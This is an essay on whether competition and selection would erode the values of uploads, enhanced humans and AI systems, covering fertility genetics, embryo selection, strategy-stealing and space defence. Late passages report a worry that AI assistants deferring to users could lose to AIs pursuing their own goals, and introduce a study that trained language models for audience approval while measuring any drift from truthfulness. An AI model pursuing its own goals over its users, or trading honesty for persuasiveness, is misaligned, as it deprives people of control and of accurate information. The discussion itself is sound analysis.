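Even if selection could not remove consciousness because no mind can work without it, people would still have a lot to lose. In Bostrom's second scenario, the workers are conscious but have no time left for humour, games, dancing, friendship, sport or philosophy. These activities helped people's ancestors to survive and reproduce, but he sees no guarantee that they will continue to do so. The fittest life in future might be one of constant drudgery, "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

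Copying makes this more plausible because it offers more efficient ways to get many of the benefits these activities used to bring. Play helps the young practise skills, but a copy starts with the original's skills. Friends help one another through bad luck, for which an upload could buy insurance. Parents spend years passing on what they know, and copying passes it on at once. People who love playing, making friends and raising children for their own sake would still want to do these things, but they would be paying for hours of hardware time that their rivals spent on work.

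Rest is harder to eliminate, since tired people work badly. Carlsmith uses holidays to illustrate the general pattern. Competition leaves workers with the amount of holiday that makes them most productive, so holidays disappear if somebody builds digital minds that need none. Uploads might lose their holidays even without being redesigned, through Shulman's method of starting each job with a fresh copy of a rested worker. Suppose one upload takes a week off, and then 10,000 copies of her rested self each work for a day. Every copy remembers the full week, but averaged across the copies, there has been only about one minute of holiday for each day of work.

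The workers might be perfectly happy. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, mentions that employers would probably select people who like working, and that uploads would be free of injuries and some other common causes of misery. It is less clear whether happiness makes people work harder. Selection would favour cheerful workers if it does, and emotionally flatter ones if it gets in the way. Hanson thinks lives like these could be well worth living. Bostrom thinks the workers' world would have lost most of what makes life valuable, even if they are conscious and none of them suffer.

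How good such a life would be depends heavily on the job. Some work requires curiosity, conversation or a sense of what will amuse other people, and competition would preserve these abilities where customers pay for them. Bostrom's list of things people enjoy for their own sake includes scientific discovery, which may remain useful for a very long time. A physicist who loved the profitable parts of her subject could easily compete with one who didn't, but she would have to give up the unprofitable questions and her free time.

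If AI does nearly all the work, drudgery no longer gives an upload an advantage, and this scenario becomes less likely. But investors would still compete, and that competition could also remove leisure. An upload who can't earn anything spends money whenever she is switched on, so her fortune grows fastest if she stays switched off and lets an AI manage it. The extreme case is an estate whose owner is never switched on, and Bostrom's outsourcing scenario also ends with nobody awake. Still, the pressure would be milder than in a labour market at subsistence level. An upload who likes to wake up for concerts can keep doing so indefinitely if she spends less than her investment income and nobody takes her property.

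### Would anyone still show off?

Bostrom considers a reason to expect play and art to survive. People have always done things with no obvious practical use, such as dancing, joking and throwing parties, and many animals put on displays. One explanation is that displays are signals that are hard to fake. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can bear, so peahens that prefer large tails end up with healthier mates. A witty speech or an expensive feast may likewise show that somebody is clever, rich or well connected. If advanced minds also needed to prove their qualities, they might keep humour and music to do so, and perhaps even consciousness.

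Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. Many natural displays exist to attract mates, and uploads may not need mates to reproduce. Advanced minds might also have better ways to prove what they are like. A bank deciding on a loan already relies more on the customer's financial statements than on her watch, and in future an auditing firm might inspect a mind and certify that it has the qualities its owner claims. Finally, future displays could have no value in themselves, like the potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest where Kwakiutl chiefs competed for prestige by destroying huge quantities of their own wealth.

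The doubt about mates is the weakest of these, because people also show off to employers, allies and voters, and uploads would still want to impress all of them. Auditing is a much more serious threat to display. An employer could test an upload without understanding its mind, by running a copy on the actual job for an afternoon, and would learn more from that than from charm at an interview. Display might last longer where a trial is impractical, for example when an upload wants to show that it will remain loyal for decades, or refuses to let anyone copy or inspect it.

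Even if display survived, it might not preserve what people value about play. Someone who tells jokes only to win contracts has a reason to stop once a certificate can win those contracts with less effort. Bostrom's eudaemonic agents enjoy such activities for their own sake, but under selection that enjoyment would last only if it made the performance more convincing or took very few resources to keep.

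### Dying out and shrinking

Bostrom distinguishes two ways of being outcompeted, of which dying out is the more familiar. Eudaemonic uploads who live on wages would die out once their wages no longer covered the rent on their hardware.

A group can shrink to a negligible share of the population without anyone being harmed. Suppose a million eudaemonic agents share a world with a million workaholics. If the workaholics increase to a trillion, the eudaemonic agents fall from half the population to one in a million, even though none of them has died or become poorer. Bostrom would still call this a disaster. He compares the growing population to a fire, consuming space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use.

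That judgement depends on what would otherwise have happened to the resources. If the eudaemonic agents would have filled a galaxy with people who enjoy their lives, losing the galaxy is an immense loss. If they would have stayed at home, it is much harder to say what they have lost. Bostrom allows that other kinds of agent can be useful to eudaemonic agents. Suppose unconscious robots make the economy a hundred times larger and keep 90% of it. The eudaemonic agents' share drops from the whole economy to a tenth, but they are ten times richer.

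People's views will also depend on how many good lives they want to exist. A small community that lasts indefinitely would satisfy someone who only wants there to be some. Someone who wants as many as possible might consider it only slightly better than extinction, because almost all the good lives that could have existed would be missing.

Becoming a small share of the population is also dangerous for eudaemonic agents. Bostrom doubts that they could protect their property forever against much richer and more numerous competitors, so a community that begins by shrinking as a proportion may end by dying out. Its members could easily miss the danger because their own lives would not have changed. They would see it only by comparing their numbers with everyone else's.

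## Would enhanced humans who cannot be copied face the same pressure?

Enhanced humans can't copy themselves, so they can't reproduce with the speed and fidelity that make selection among uploads so strong. Hanson's argument doesn't apply to them as it stands, but competition could still change them in either of two ways.

A trait could spread among enhanced people who cannot be copied in two ways. One is differential reproduction, in which people with the trait have more children than others and pass it on. This is selection in the strict sense, and it takes generations. The other is choice under competition, in which people acquire the trait, or give it to their children, because it helps in getting jobs. This can happen within a single generation, even if everyone has the same number of children. If employers began to prefer staff who took a drug that made dull work absorbing, a whole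 profession might change in a few years.

### People who want fewer children than they could raise

Bostrom says humans are in "evolutionary disequilibrium", meaning that their inherited desires no longer lead them to have as many surviving children as they could. For most of human history, wanting sex and caring for the babies that followed was enough to produce large families. Contraception now lets people have sex without having children, and couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support, even though welfare programmes would keep any extra ones alive.

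If technology and society stayed unchanged for long enough, selection would close this gap. Bostrom expects that people would come to want descendants for their own sake, or to feel a strong aversion to birth control. In *The Future of Humanity*, he adds that they might also lose their taste for long education, which delays parenthood. Cultural selection could have this effect sooner than genetic selection. The Hutterites, for example, had nine children per family and kept growing in number even though many members left. Under these unchanging conditions, the economist Thomas Malthus would eventually be right that population growth pushes incomes back down to subsistence level.

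But conditions change. Bostrom has also said that biological evolution "is not the main engine of change" in human life at present, because social and technological change are faster. A trait that leads to large families in one century may lead to small ones in the next, so selection could keep changing direction for a long time.

### Selection in people alive today

Some of the best evidence comes from Iceland, where researchers have genetic data on a large part of the population and a family tree that covers almost everyone born since 1910. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) used a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, to predict each person's years of education. Among 109,120 people born between 1910 and 1975, women whose score was one standard deviation higher had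 0.084 fewer children on average, and men had 0.054 fewer.

The main reason was that people with high scores started families later, by about seven months for women. When the team left out children whose mothers were 21 or younger, a woman's score no longer predicted how many children she had.

As a result, the average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. The score explains less than 4% of the variation in schooling, so Kong and colleagues also estimated that IQ would fall by about 0.3 points per decade if the rest of the genetic influence behaved the same way. Measured IQ rose about ten times as fast between 1932 and 1978, probably because people's surroundings had changed. Anyone who looked only at test results would therefore have missed the selection in Iceland.

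*Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) found a similar pattern across many traits in a larger British sample. It compared 33 polygenic scores for 409,629 people of European descent in UK Biobank, a large health study, with how many children they had relative to others born in the same year. After the researchers weighted the sample to resemble the wider population, 23 of the scores were clearly linked to number of children. People whose scores predicted higher earnings, more education or better health tended to have fewer children. The effects were small, but much stronger among poorer people than richer ones.

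Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain this with the economics of family size. A higher wage makes children easier to afford, but it also makes every hour spent looking after them cost more in lost pay. In their model each child takes up a share b of a parent's time, and income Y brings satisfaction u(Y). A rise in the wage then changes the appeal of another child by:

−b × u′(Y) − b × Y × u″(Y)

The first term is the extra pay the parent would give up. The second is positive because u″ is negative, which means that richer people miss lost income less. If people value every doubling of their income equally, the two terms cancel. In Britain the lost pay seems to matter more, especially for people on low incomes or without a partner.

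Uploads face a different balance because a copy costs money but takes hardly any of the original's time. Uploads who earn more can buy more copies, so Hanson expects selection to favour productive workers. Among living Britons, selection works slightly against such workers.

Neither study shows what selection will do in future. Kong and colleagues stress that the effect could change in size or even direction in a different society. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that education had opposite effects on men's and women's family sizes, so selection on the same trait can act in opposite directions at once. Mikhailova (2023), in *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans*, warns that few such studies cover nonwhite populations and that hidden differences between groups within a sample can mislead researchers.

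### Large families and the people who leave them

Convictions, like genes, can spread because the people who hold them have more children. Bostrom cites a study of twins in which Roman Catholic women had about 20% more reproductive success than women of other religions. Suppose 1% of a population belongs to a community whose couples have four children each, while all other couples have two. If everyone stays in the community they were born into and marries within it, the odds formula from the discussion of uploads applies, with the community starting at odds of 1 to 99 and the odds doubling every generation. The community exceeds half the population after seven generations, or about 175 years. With nine children per couple, it would reach 48% after three generations.

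But people do leave such communities. The table shows what happens if a fixed share of each generation joins the majority and has two children per couple from then on.

| Children who leave | Community's growth per generation | Generations to pass half | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ×2.0 | 7 | 100% |
| 10% | ×1.8 | 9 | 80% |
| 20% | ×1.6 | 13 | 60% |
| 25% | ×1.5 | never | 50% |
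| 50% | ×1.0 | never | 0% |

When a quarter of the children leave, the community keeps growing but never exceeds half the population, because those who leave make the majority grow just as fast. When half leave, the community stops growing. A lineage of uploads, whose copies all begin with the same convictions, would start near the top of the table.

Researchers disagree about whether large families will end the worldwide fall in birth rates. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, began with the United Nations' population model. It assumes that once a country has completed the shift to small families, its fertility will hover around a fixed level. They replaced this assumption with a formula from animal and plant breeding:

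change in fertility per generation = h² × (θ − f)

Here f is the average number of children per woman, and θ is the average number of children in a child's own family. θ is larger than f because big families contain more children. Under the distribution of family sizes that Collins and Page assume, if women have two children on average, the average child is in a family of three. The heritability, h², is the share of the differences in family size that comes from genetic differences. They set it at 0.3, so in that case fertility would rise by 0.3 children per generation. Their median projection for the end of this century is 2.21 children per woman and a world population of 12.4 billion, compared with 1.82 and 11.3 billion in the original model.

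Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, reply that inheritance alone can't guarantee growth. If children of small families never switch to having large ones, the high-fertility group grows only if its women have, on average, more than one daughter who stays high-fertility. In another example, people switch in both directions. High-fertility women have an average of 1.2 daughters, 80% of whom take after their mothers. Other women have an average of 0.33 daughters, a quarter of whom switch to the high-fertility way of life. Once its make-up has settled, the population still shrinks by just over 1% per generation, even though about three quarters of it is high-fertility.

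High-fertility groups are also having fewer children than they used to. Arenberg and colleagues found that in 46 of 48 mostly developing countries, younger women had fewer children by age 30 than older women had by the same age. When they divided India into 16 groups by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence, the number fell in every group.

Arenberg and colleagues seem to have the better case for this century. Collins and Page's formula implies that a person with one extra sibling will have 0.3 more children. But *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* reports that each extra sibling is associated with only about 4% higher fertility, or 0.08 children where the average is two. At that rate the rebound would be about a quarter as fast. Collins and Page also acknowledge that new ways of life could hold fertility down,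 and mention AI and very attractive virtual reality as possible causes. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran 2016) describes one model that predicts low fertility will last only if lifestyles that favour small families keep appearing. Such lifestyles have appeared often in the past two centuries, so it would be rash to assume they will stop.

This dispute is mostly about how many people there will be, but value erosion depends on what kinds of people they are. As the shrinking population example shows, one type can become a large majority while total numbers fall. Hanson notes in *Future Fertility* that groups such as the Hutterites and Mormons are slowly becoming a larger share of the population, but he warns that any one group may split up or blend into the rest of society.

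### Choosing embryos

Parents can already change a child's traits much faster than selection changes a population's. In 2025 the American companies Nucleus Genomics and Herasight began openly selling predictions of embryos' intelligence to people having fertility treatment. A couple has several embryos created in a laboratory and tested, then uses the scores to choose which one to implant. They can choose only among the combinations of their own genes that these embryos happen to have, because the procedure adds no new genes.

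The Icelandic data give a rough idea of the gain. Kong and colleagues found that each standard deviation in the score was associated with 3.8 more IQ points. Embryos from the same couple differ less than unrelated people do, and the standard deviation of their scores is typically about 0.71 times the population's. The best of five embryos scores on average 1.16 of these embryo standard deviations above the couple's average, or 0.82 population standard deviations. Choosing the best of five would therefore add about 3 IQ points, and choosing the best of ten about 4.

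Those figures could be too high or too low. Scores have improved since 2017, which would increase the gain. But the 3.8 points come from comparing people who grew up in different homes. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui point out that such comparisons can exaggerate a score's effect, partly because parents' genes also shape the home their children grow up in. Embryos from one couple would share that home, so the difference between them should be smaller. Predictions are also less reliable for families whose ancestry differs from that of the original studies' participants, who were mostly European. And some couples don't have five usable embryos to choose from.

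Even a modest gain from embryo selection is large compared with the effect of natural selection. Picking the best of five embryos raises a child's genetic score for education by about as much as natural selection would lower the Icelandic average in eight centuries. If one birth in thirty came from such a choice, the gain would cancel a generation's decline. The traits parents want in their children could therefore matter far more than how many children they have.

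Gene editing could go further, because parents would no longer be limited to their own genes. The first babies with edited DNA were born in China in 2018 (Schaefer, 2019, *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement*), and the experiment was widely condemned. Editing embryos for intelligence or temperament is much harder, since these traits depend on many genes whose effects nobody understands well.

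### Gains that vanish when everyone has them

A positional advantage helps its owner only by putting her ahead of other people. Suppose a hundred children will compete for ten good jobs, and parents can give a child a tolerance for long hours that leaves little appetite for play. The first few children to have it will probably get jobs, so other parents have a reason to follow. Once all hundred children have it, each again has a one in ten chance of a job, but now has little appetite for play. Any couple that abstains puts their child at a disadvantage against 99 others who don't mind the hours.

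Many enhancements are only partly positional. Resistance to disease is worth having even if everyone else has it too. Higher intelligence might help someone beat other job applicants, but it might also help her enjoy mathematics or discover a new drug. Competition does the most damage when a trait is highly positional and harms the worker but not the employer, such as a dislike of holidays.

The bioethicist Robert Sparrow argues that progress would make such a race worse. *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (Sparrow, 2015) describes an "enhanced rat race" in which each cohort risks losing out to the next in competition for important social goods. *Yesterday's child* (Sparrow, 2019) applies the idea to gene editing. A child conceived in 2035 would have better enhancements than one conceived in 2030, and one conceived in 2040 would have better ones still. The older children could never catch up,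 because the most powerful edits have to be made in the embryo. Parents would also never reach a best time to conceive, because a child conceived a year later would always have better genes.

People already fall behind as they age or as their skills go out of date, but Sparrow thinks obsolete genes would be worse. Everyone ages, and most people keep their abilities for much of their lives. Workers with outdated skills can retrain, and may be up to date in the rest of their lives. People also tend to regard their genes as a deeper part of themselves than their skills. He admits that nobody knows how obsolescence would feel, and that children who grew up with it might get used to it.

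Sparrow's argument depends heavily on the speed of progress. *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* calls the assumption of rapid progress an "empirical speculation" and notes that Schaefer disputes it. Sparrow accepts it only for the sake of argument, because he thinks enhancement will hardly be practical in the next few decades without it. He concedes that slow progress would produce something much closer to ordinary ageing. He also acknowledges that it takes a long time to learn whether an edit has worked. If an edit is supposed to make people more productive at forty, finding out takes forty years, so new versions can hardly arrive every five years.

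Embryo selection can improve without this wait, because researchers can refine the scores using data from people who are already adults. When Kong and colleagues added data on 111,349 people from UK Biobank, their score explained 3.74% of the variation in schooling, up from 2.52%. That would make the gain from choosing among embryos about 22% larger. So something like Sparrow's obsolescence may arrive first through better predictions. It would probably be mild, because parents can never select an embryo better than the best one they produce.

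Obsolescence also takes away only the positional part of a gain, meaning the advantage over other people. A woman whose parents gave her ten extra years of healthy life may lose a promotion to a younger person who got twenty, which is a real loss, but she still has her ten years.

### How much of the upload argument carries over

Differential reproduction is a weak threat to enhanced humans for the next few centuries. It works slowly, many children live differently from their parents, and current selection doesn't favour the tireless workers of Hanson's economy. Enhancement might weaken the threat further, because parents who can choose traits may choose ones they lack, as when two workaholics choose to have a playful child. The main exception would be an enhancement that made people want very large families and want their children to feel the same way.

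Choice under competition applies much better to enhanced humans. Enhanced lawyers couldn't be copied like Hanson's contract lawyer, but if a treatment made existing lawyers content with $25 a day, more people would be willing to work at that wage. A treatment for adults could spread in months. One that works only on embryos would take about 25 years to reach the labour market, though parents might feel pressure to use it immediately.

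An upload who can't earn her rent loses her hardware, but a family that turns down the latest enhancement can still have children, though its members may end up with worse jobs. In Britain, people with lower earning potential have slightly more children. As long as those who lose out can afford to raise a family, the traits that employers dislike would survive, and parents in a later generation could choose them again. Competition among enhanced humans could still make playful or easygoing people rare, but it would be less likely to eliminate them.

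AI may also remove the economic reward for enhancement. A child conceived in 2026 will start work in the mid-2040s at the earliest, and by then AI may do most jobs better and more cheaply than any enhanced human. Parents would then have little reason to sacrifice a child's capacity for play for an advantage at work. They might still compete over attractiveness, social status or political influence, where people may continue to prefer other humans to AI.

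All this assumes that enhanced humans compete mainly with one another. If they share a world with uploads who may copy themselves freely, their slow reproduction protects their character but not their share of the population.

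## Do good values have to lose in competition?

In a July 2025 talk, Carlsmith distinguished two problems that people often confuse. One is the negative-sum race, in which competition leaves every party worse off than if all had shown restraint. The other arises when one party's values make it better at competing. The parties can agree to end a race that none of them enjoys, but agreement can't do much about a rival who likes to compete.

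Arms races are usually negative-sum. Suppose two lineages of uploads each earn $100 a year and spend $40 of it on weapons, each because the other does. If both cut back to $10, their relative strength stays the same, and each has $30 more for things it enjoys. Both would sign a treaty if they could trust each other to keep it. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about cases like this, because nobody wants the waste and better technology may make promises more credible.

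Now suppose one of the lineages loves weapons for their own sake. The treaty would take away something it wants and give it nothing in return. Carlsmith calls agents like this "locusts", though he came to regret that the word makes them sound like pests and suggested "power maximizer" instead. A power maximizer values growth and resources for their own sake. It might respect a border if war would slow its growth more than peace would, but it won't agree that everybody should grow more slowly.

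Hanson's contract lawyers could have either problem. If they all work sixteen hours a day only because the others do, they would all vote for an eight-hour limit, and a steward that enforced it would be doing what they asked. If some of them would choose sixteen hours anyway, somebody would have to impose the limit on them.

### Copying a rival's strategy

The main reason to think good values need not lose is the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that agents with good values can copy any strategy their competitors use and so have no built-in disadvantage. The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, which shows that the second player can't have a strategy that is certain to win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy herself, since an extra mark on the board never hurts. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano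 (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applied the idea to competition between humans and AI systems with different goals.

In Carlsmith's example, somebody who wants as much happiness as possible competes with a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible. Both need energy, factories and protection from each other. They can behave identically until the end, when one makes happy people and the other makes paperclips.

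People with good values can compete without doing the work themselves. Carlsmith expects AI to outcompete biological humans at almost every job eventually, but he distinguishes labour from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a guard for their children don't have to be good at fighting. Similarly, an upload who loves long dinners could let an AI earn her living and spend the profits on those dinners. If her rival's AI is no better than hers, the outcome depends on how much of the profit each owner spends, and how soon.

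Christiano had already argued in *Why might the future be good?* (2013) that such a contest favors patient people, whether or not they are selfish. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people will first gather resources, just like a rival who wants to fill it with copies of himself, or find allies to stop him. Patient investors end up richer than impatient ones, and people who care about politics a century from now will use their influence to shape it rather than to win this year's victories. After a thousand years, Christiano expects the most influential people to be those who cared at the start about how things would turn out.

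History doesn't look much like this, and Christiano gives two reasons. First, animals don't plan far ahead. A rabbit can't decide to breed now to get something it wants ten generations later, so evolution could only give it the urge to breed. Second, children are poor copies of their parents' values. Charitable foundations have the same problem, because they must keep hiring from the general population and their aims drift back towards what most people want. Uploads copy their values much more accurately, but a new upload has the same foresight and self-control as the human she came from.

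A commenter objected that the argument assumes people will build far-sighted minds with stable values before selection has changed those values very much. Christiano agreed that this was a gap. He thought people were more likely than not to build such minds in time, but put the probability below 90%.

### The race to the last galaxy

Shulman had worked through an extreme case in 2012. Two civilisations begin to colonise an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with happy people, and the Locusts only want to expand. Both send out probes that build more probes wherever they land. Each probe has to carry an enormous library of navigation and engineering data, so an extra instruction to start making happy people once the expansion is over takes up almost no room. Shulman suggests it might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. After ten billion light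 years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which is far less than the difference made by the chance positions of the stars.

Probes can spread only so far, because the universe is expanding and galaxies beyond a few billion light years are receding too fast for anyone to reach. Without this limit, even that lag would eventually be fatal, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones.

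The Locusts might also burn up whole galaxies to gain a little speed. Shulman replies that the Eudaimonians could do the same at first and stop when there was little left to claim. How many galaxies this would save depends on when they could stop. Most of a sphere's volume lies near its surface, so if they burned everything they passed for the first 90% of the distance, about 27% of the galaxies would still be intact. If they had to burn everything for 99% of the distance, only 3% would be.

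Uploads in an ordinary economy have no such finish line. In the earlier example, two lineages with equal fortunes each earn 5% a year, and one spends 3% of its wealth while the other spends 1%. If the spenders instead hold themselves to 1% for 240 years, a starting fortune of $1 million grows to about $12 billion, still half of the combined wealth. They then decide that they have waited long enough and start spending their whole income, some $600 million a year. If the savers carry on as before, the spenders' share falls to 1% of the total after another 117 years.

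People who stop saving remain as rich as they were, but if Bostrom is right to doubt that a small minority could protect its property forever, they have stopped too early, and there may never be a right time to stop. An upload at subsistence level can't save at all, because her wages go entirely on rent. She can only give up pleasures such as dinner, not postpone them. People who do postpone those pleasures for 240 years might no longer want them by the end.

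### When copying doesn't work

A power-maximiser has an advantage that even the paperclip machine lacks. If burning a galaxy gets it to the next one 1% sooner, it burns the galaxy and loses nothing it cares about. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for something has to sacrifice it to keep up. Carlsmith admits that he is choosing the opponent. Some imaginable value system is bound to beat yours, but perhaps nothing in the real world would ever produce it.

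Something close to it might still develop gradually. Christiano observes that organisations that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while those that value it only as a means have trouble deciding to expand without compromising their values. An upload who has to persuade herself to make each extra copy is in the second position, and her lineage would grow faster if she came to enjoy making them.

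Moral constraints cause a different difficulty. An agent who refuses to lie or steal can't copy a strategy that depends on lying and stealing, and patience doesn't help, because the harm happens during the competition. For example, Shulman's superorganisms get some of their productivity by deleting workers at the end of each short job, and a lineage that regards deletion as killing can't use that method. Carlsmith is wary of drawing comfort from the success of liberal societies, since about a hundred years of evidence covers very few of the possible political arrangements.

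Some good agents have dependants to protect. An upload whose parents are still biological needs the Earth to stay habitable, and a rival who doesn't care about the Earth can threaten it to get his way.

Making sure that successors share one's values also slows a lineage down. A lineage could avoid this by making only exact copies, but it would then fall behind one that redesigned its minds. A redesigned mind may want different things, so a careful lineage would have to test each new design before trusting it with any power. A lineage that is happy for its successors to prosper, whatever they want, can skip the tests, and even a slight gain in speed would compound. One forum writer who develops this argument gives at least a 30% chance that competition will go on shaping values indefinitely.

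Incautious agents save time in a similar way. Carlsmith imagines somebody whose strategy causes a great deal of suffering, and who would be horrified to realise it but never stops to check. People who do stop to check arrive later. In the comments on Christiano's 2019 post, the computer engineer Wei Dai raised the related worry that an AI assistant that defers to its user may lose to an AI that pursues its own goals, because people make mistakes and can't follow very complicated plans. Christiano answered that a good assistant would give its user what she would want on reflection, which includes keeping her options open and staying in control. He added that it wouldn't be limited to plans as narrow as starting a car company. But he shared the concern that people might hand their resources to an untrustworthy AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

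For uploads, the disadvantages of having scruples and of checking successors look more serious than the threat from pure power-maximisers. These disadvantages arise even against ordinary competitors, and they recur in every round of copying.

### Patient egoists

The writer Brian Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, accepts part of Christiano's case. He thinks it plausible that selection won't eliminate altruism, because altruists who plan ahead may compete as hard as anyone. But he expects them to remain a minority, because much of today's altruism comes from emotions that evolved for other reasons and that competition may eliminate, and because many governments and corporations also plan ahead in pursuit of other goals.

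He doubts in particular that caring about the distant future gives altruists an edge. Patient investors earn more, but it is less clear how thinking about the next million years would help someone displace a company that is merely shrewd about the next ten. Rich people with selfish aims will also invest in advanced AI. And egoists who expect to live for billions of years, as uploads with backups might, have as much reason to be patient as any altruist. This weakens Christiano's reason for expecting concern for one's own narrow future to die out, which was that people with longer horizons would gain influence at its expense.

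Tomasik also distinguishes kindness between equals from kindness to the weak. Powerful agents will keep helping one another because they benefit from it. Helping those who can't return the favour, such as animals or simple digital minds, brings no such benefit, and he suspects that compassion for them will fade if the future is strongly competitive. *Should we expect the future to be good* challenges Christiano's argument more broadly, disputing the claims that people who care about the long term will gain disproportionate influence, that they share his values, and that a future in their hands would therefore be good. It concludes that we should be deeply uncertain.

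Tomasik seems right about the egoists, but Christiano's argument doesn't require altruists to win everything. He thinks people who deliberately try to make the world good would produce most of its value even with 1% of the resources, because self-interested people have little reason to create large populations or make sure new minds are happy. The question is then whether a small minority could keep its 1%.

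### Could anybody take it from them?

Defence dominance is a condition in which holding resources is much easier than seizing them. If it obtains, the long-dinner lineage can stop saving and enjoy its fortune, and Shulman's Eudaimonians can turn to making people happy without fear of the Locusts next door. (Assadi counts it among three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future.)

In space the main argument for it is distance. *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains the trouble with invasion ships, which have to slow down when they arrive. Facilities at home can launch them, but nobody at the other end will help them stop, so they must carry the fuel for braking and then more fuel to accelerate that fuel. The relativistic rocket equation shows how bad this gets. If v is the ship's speed and u the speed of its exhaust, both as fractions of the speed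 of light, then:

mass before braking ÷ mass after = ((1 + v) ÷ (1 − v)) to the power 1/(2u)

With exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light, a ship travelling at half the speed of light needs 242 tonnes of fuel to brake for every tonne it delivers. At four fifths, it needs about 59,000 tonnes. The first colonists of an empty galaxy have to brake too, but they can send a tiny seed and let it grow. An invader has to bring enough to beat an industry that is already there, and the defenders can see it coming. Missiles don't need to brake, but they can only destroy things.

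The AI researcher Beren Millidge has analysed war between galaxies. According to PulseAugur's *Intergalactic war theory suggests defense dominance, shaping cosmic future*, Millidge concludes that defence would win and that galaxies would stay with whoever reached them first.

Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are that defenders would have the advantage in space. Sceptics point out that it is easy to release a lot of energy at a chosen point and very hard to build anything that can survive it. The most efficient structures in space might be enormous and unable to dodge, so defenders would have to settle for less efficient ones. An attacker might also be able to make a star explode. In the worst case, someone could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

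One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance of defence dominance at about 80%, and inferred that leaving power-maximisers completely alone would reduce the future's expected value by roughly 20%. The commenter also gave about a 40% chance that agents could cause vacuum decay, and treated this as a separate danger. These are one person's considered guesses, and the 20% figure also depends on good agents getting their fair share whenever defence is dominant. They might not, because if power-maximisers reach most of the galaxies first, defence dominance protects their claims too.

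We can also learn little from it about uploads who live close together. Galaxies are millions of light years apart, whereas two lineages might rent space in the same building. Until they leave the solar system, their safety and property will depend mostly on laws and courts, but also on locks, computer security and whoever can switch off the machines.

### Did competition make people kind?

All of this treats good values as something competition threatens and agents must protect. Millidge argued almost the reverse in a keynote talk in December 2025. Humans evolved under severe competition and turned out capable of friendship, love and a sense of justice, so a theory in which competition destroys all such things must be wrong somewhere.

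His first example is plankton. Many kinds coexist even though they compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere. Part of the explanation is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type loses its advantage as it becomes common, because others evolve to exploit or resist it. Suppose workaholic uploads multiply 10% faster than everyone else when they are rare, and that this advantage falls steadily until it would be a 10% disadvantage if they were the whole population. They will spread to half the population and stop. The odds formula for uploads assumes a constant advantage, so it would wrongly predict that they take over completely.

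Variety alone isn't worth much, as plankton also show. Millidge's more important claim is that competition produces cooperation. A group that works together beats individuals who fight one another, provided it can deal with members who cheat. Millidge thinks many human values began as ways to deal with cheating. It is hard to work out whether a particular theft would benefit the thief, so people learned not to steal. Each generation refined such rules and taught them to the next, until they became ideas like honour and duty. Cooperation has evolved independently in many animals, so he sees no reason why competing AI systems shouldn't develop something similar.

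He thinks it would happen only under certain conditions. Agents need to be close enough in power to need one another. An agent stronger than any other still has to worry about alliances, unless it is stronger than all the others combined. Agents also need to be separate, because minds that can merge don't need to bargain. It helps if they want many different things, which gives them more to trade. Trust and honour matter only where cheating is possible, so they would be pointless among minds that could read one another perfectly. Finally, rules like "don't steal" are useful to agents that lack the resources to keep recalculating the best time to betray their friends.

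Uploads would meet all of these conditions at first, because they would start out human, but copying would weaken some of them. A lineage with a billion members hardly needs the goodwill of a lineage with ten. An employer who can test a copy in private doesn't have to trust the original. The limits on calculation would last longest, since even a fast upload thinks with a human brain's methods, though she could rent a module to scheme for her.

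Critics of the talk accept that competition can produce cooperation but deny that this is the same as friendship. A real friend values the friendship for itself, whereas someone who cooperates only for the benefits will drop her allies when the benefits stop, as a child stops asking her parents for lifts once she can drive. Capable minds could cooperate for purely strategic reasons, without anything that people cherish about friendship. One critic observed that corporations have reputations and honour agreements, but that a world containing only corporations would be dead.

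Cooperation also needn't include the weak. Humans evolved to be decent to others of roughly equal power, but they have shown animals much less decency. Tomasik shares this worry, and Millidge's conditions support it, because his explanation of cooperation doesn't cover agents that have nothing to offer and no power to retaliate.

The replies to these critics conceded that competition doesn't reliably produce goodness. It can, and in human evolution it did, but a society of cooperating AI systems might have no room for humans. The argument still counts against the simplest picture of selection, in which anything that isn't ruthless disappears.

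Millidge's argument is in tension with Christiano's, though. It depends on minds planning badly enough to rely on rules and affections, while Christiano's requires them to plan so well that they can imitate ruthless rivals for centuries and still remember why they are doing it. As uploads got better at planning, competition would favor sincere kindness less, and anyone who was still kind would have to protect that kindness deliberately.

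### Language models that compete for customers

Real experiments on this are scarce, but El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained AI language models to win an audience and measured what else changed. The title alludes to Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, which named the sacrifice of values to competition after an ancient god. (Carlsmith thinks the essay blurs his two problems.)

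The researchers used two small open models, Qwen and Llama, with about eight billion parameters each. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches for real products, statements for real political candidates, or social media posts about real news stories. Another AI model, playing 20 characters with different life stories, chose between the two messages in each pair. In one method, the researchers then trained the model only on the winning messages. In the other, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of both messages. They instructed the model to remain truthful throughout. A larger model then checked the messages about new products, candidates and stories against the original facts.

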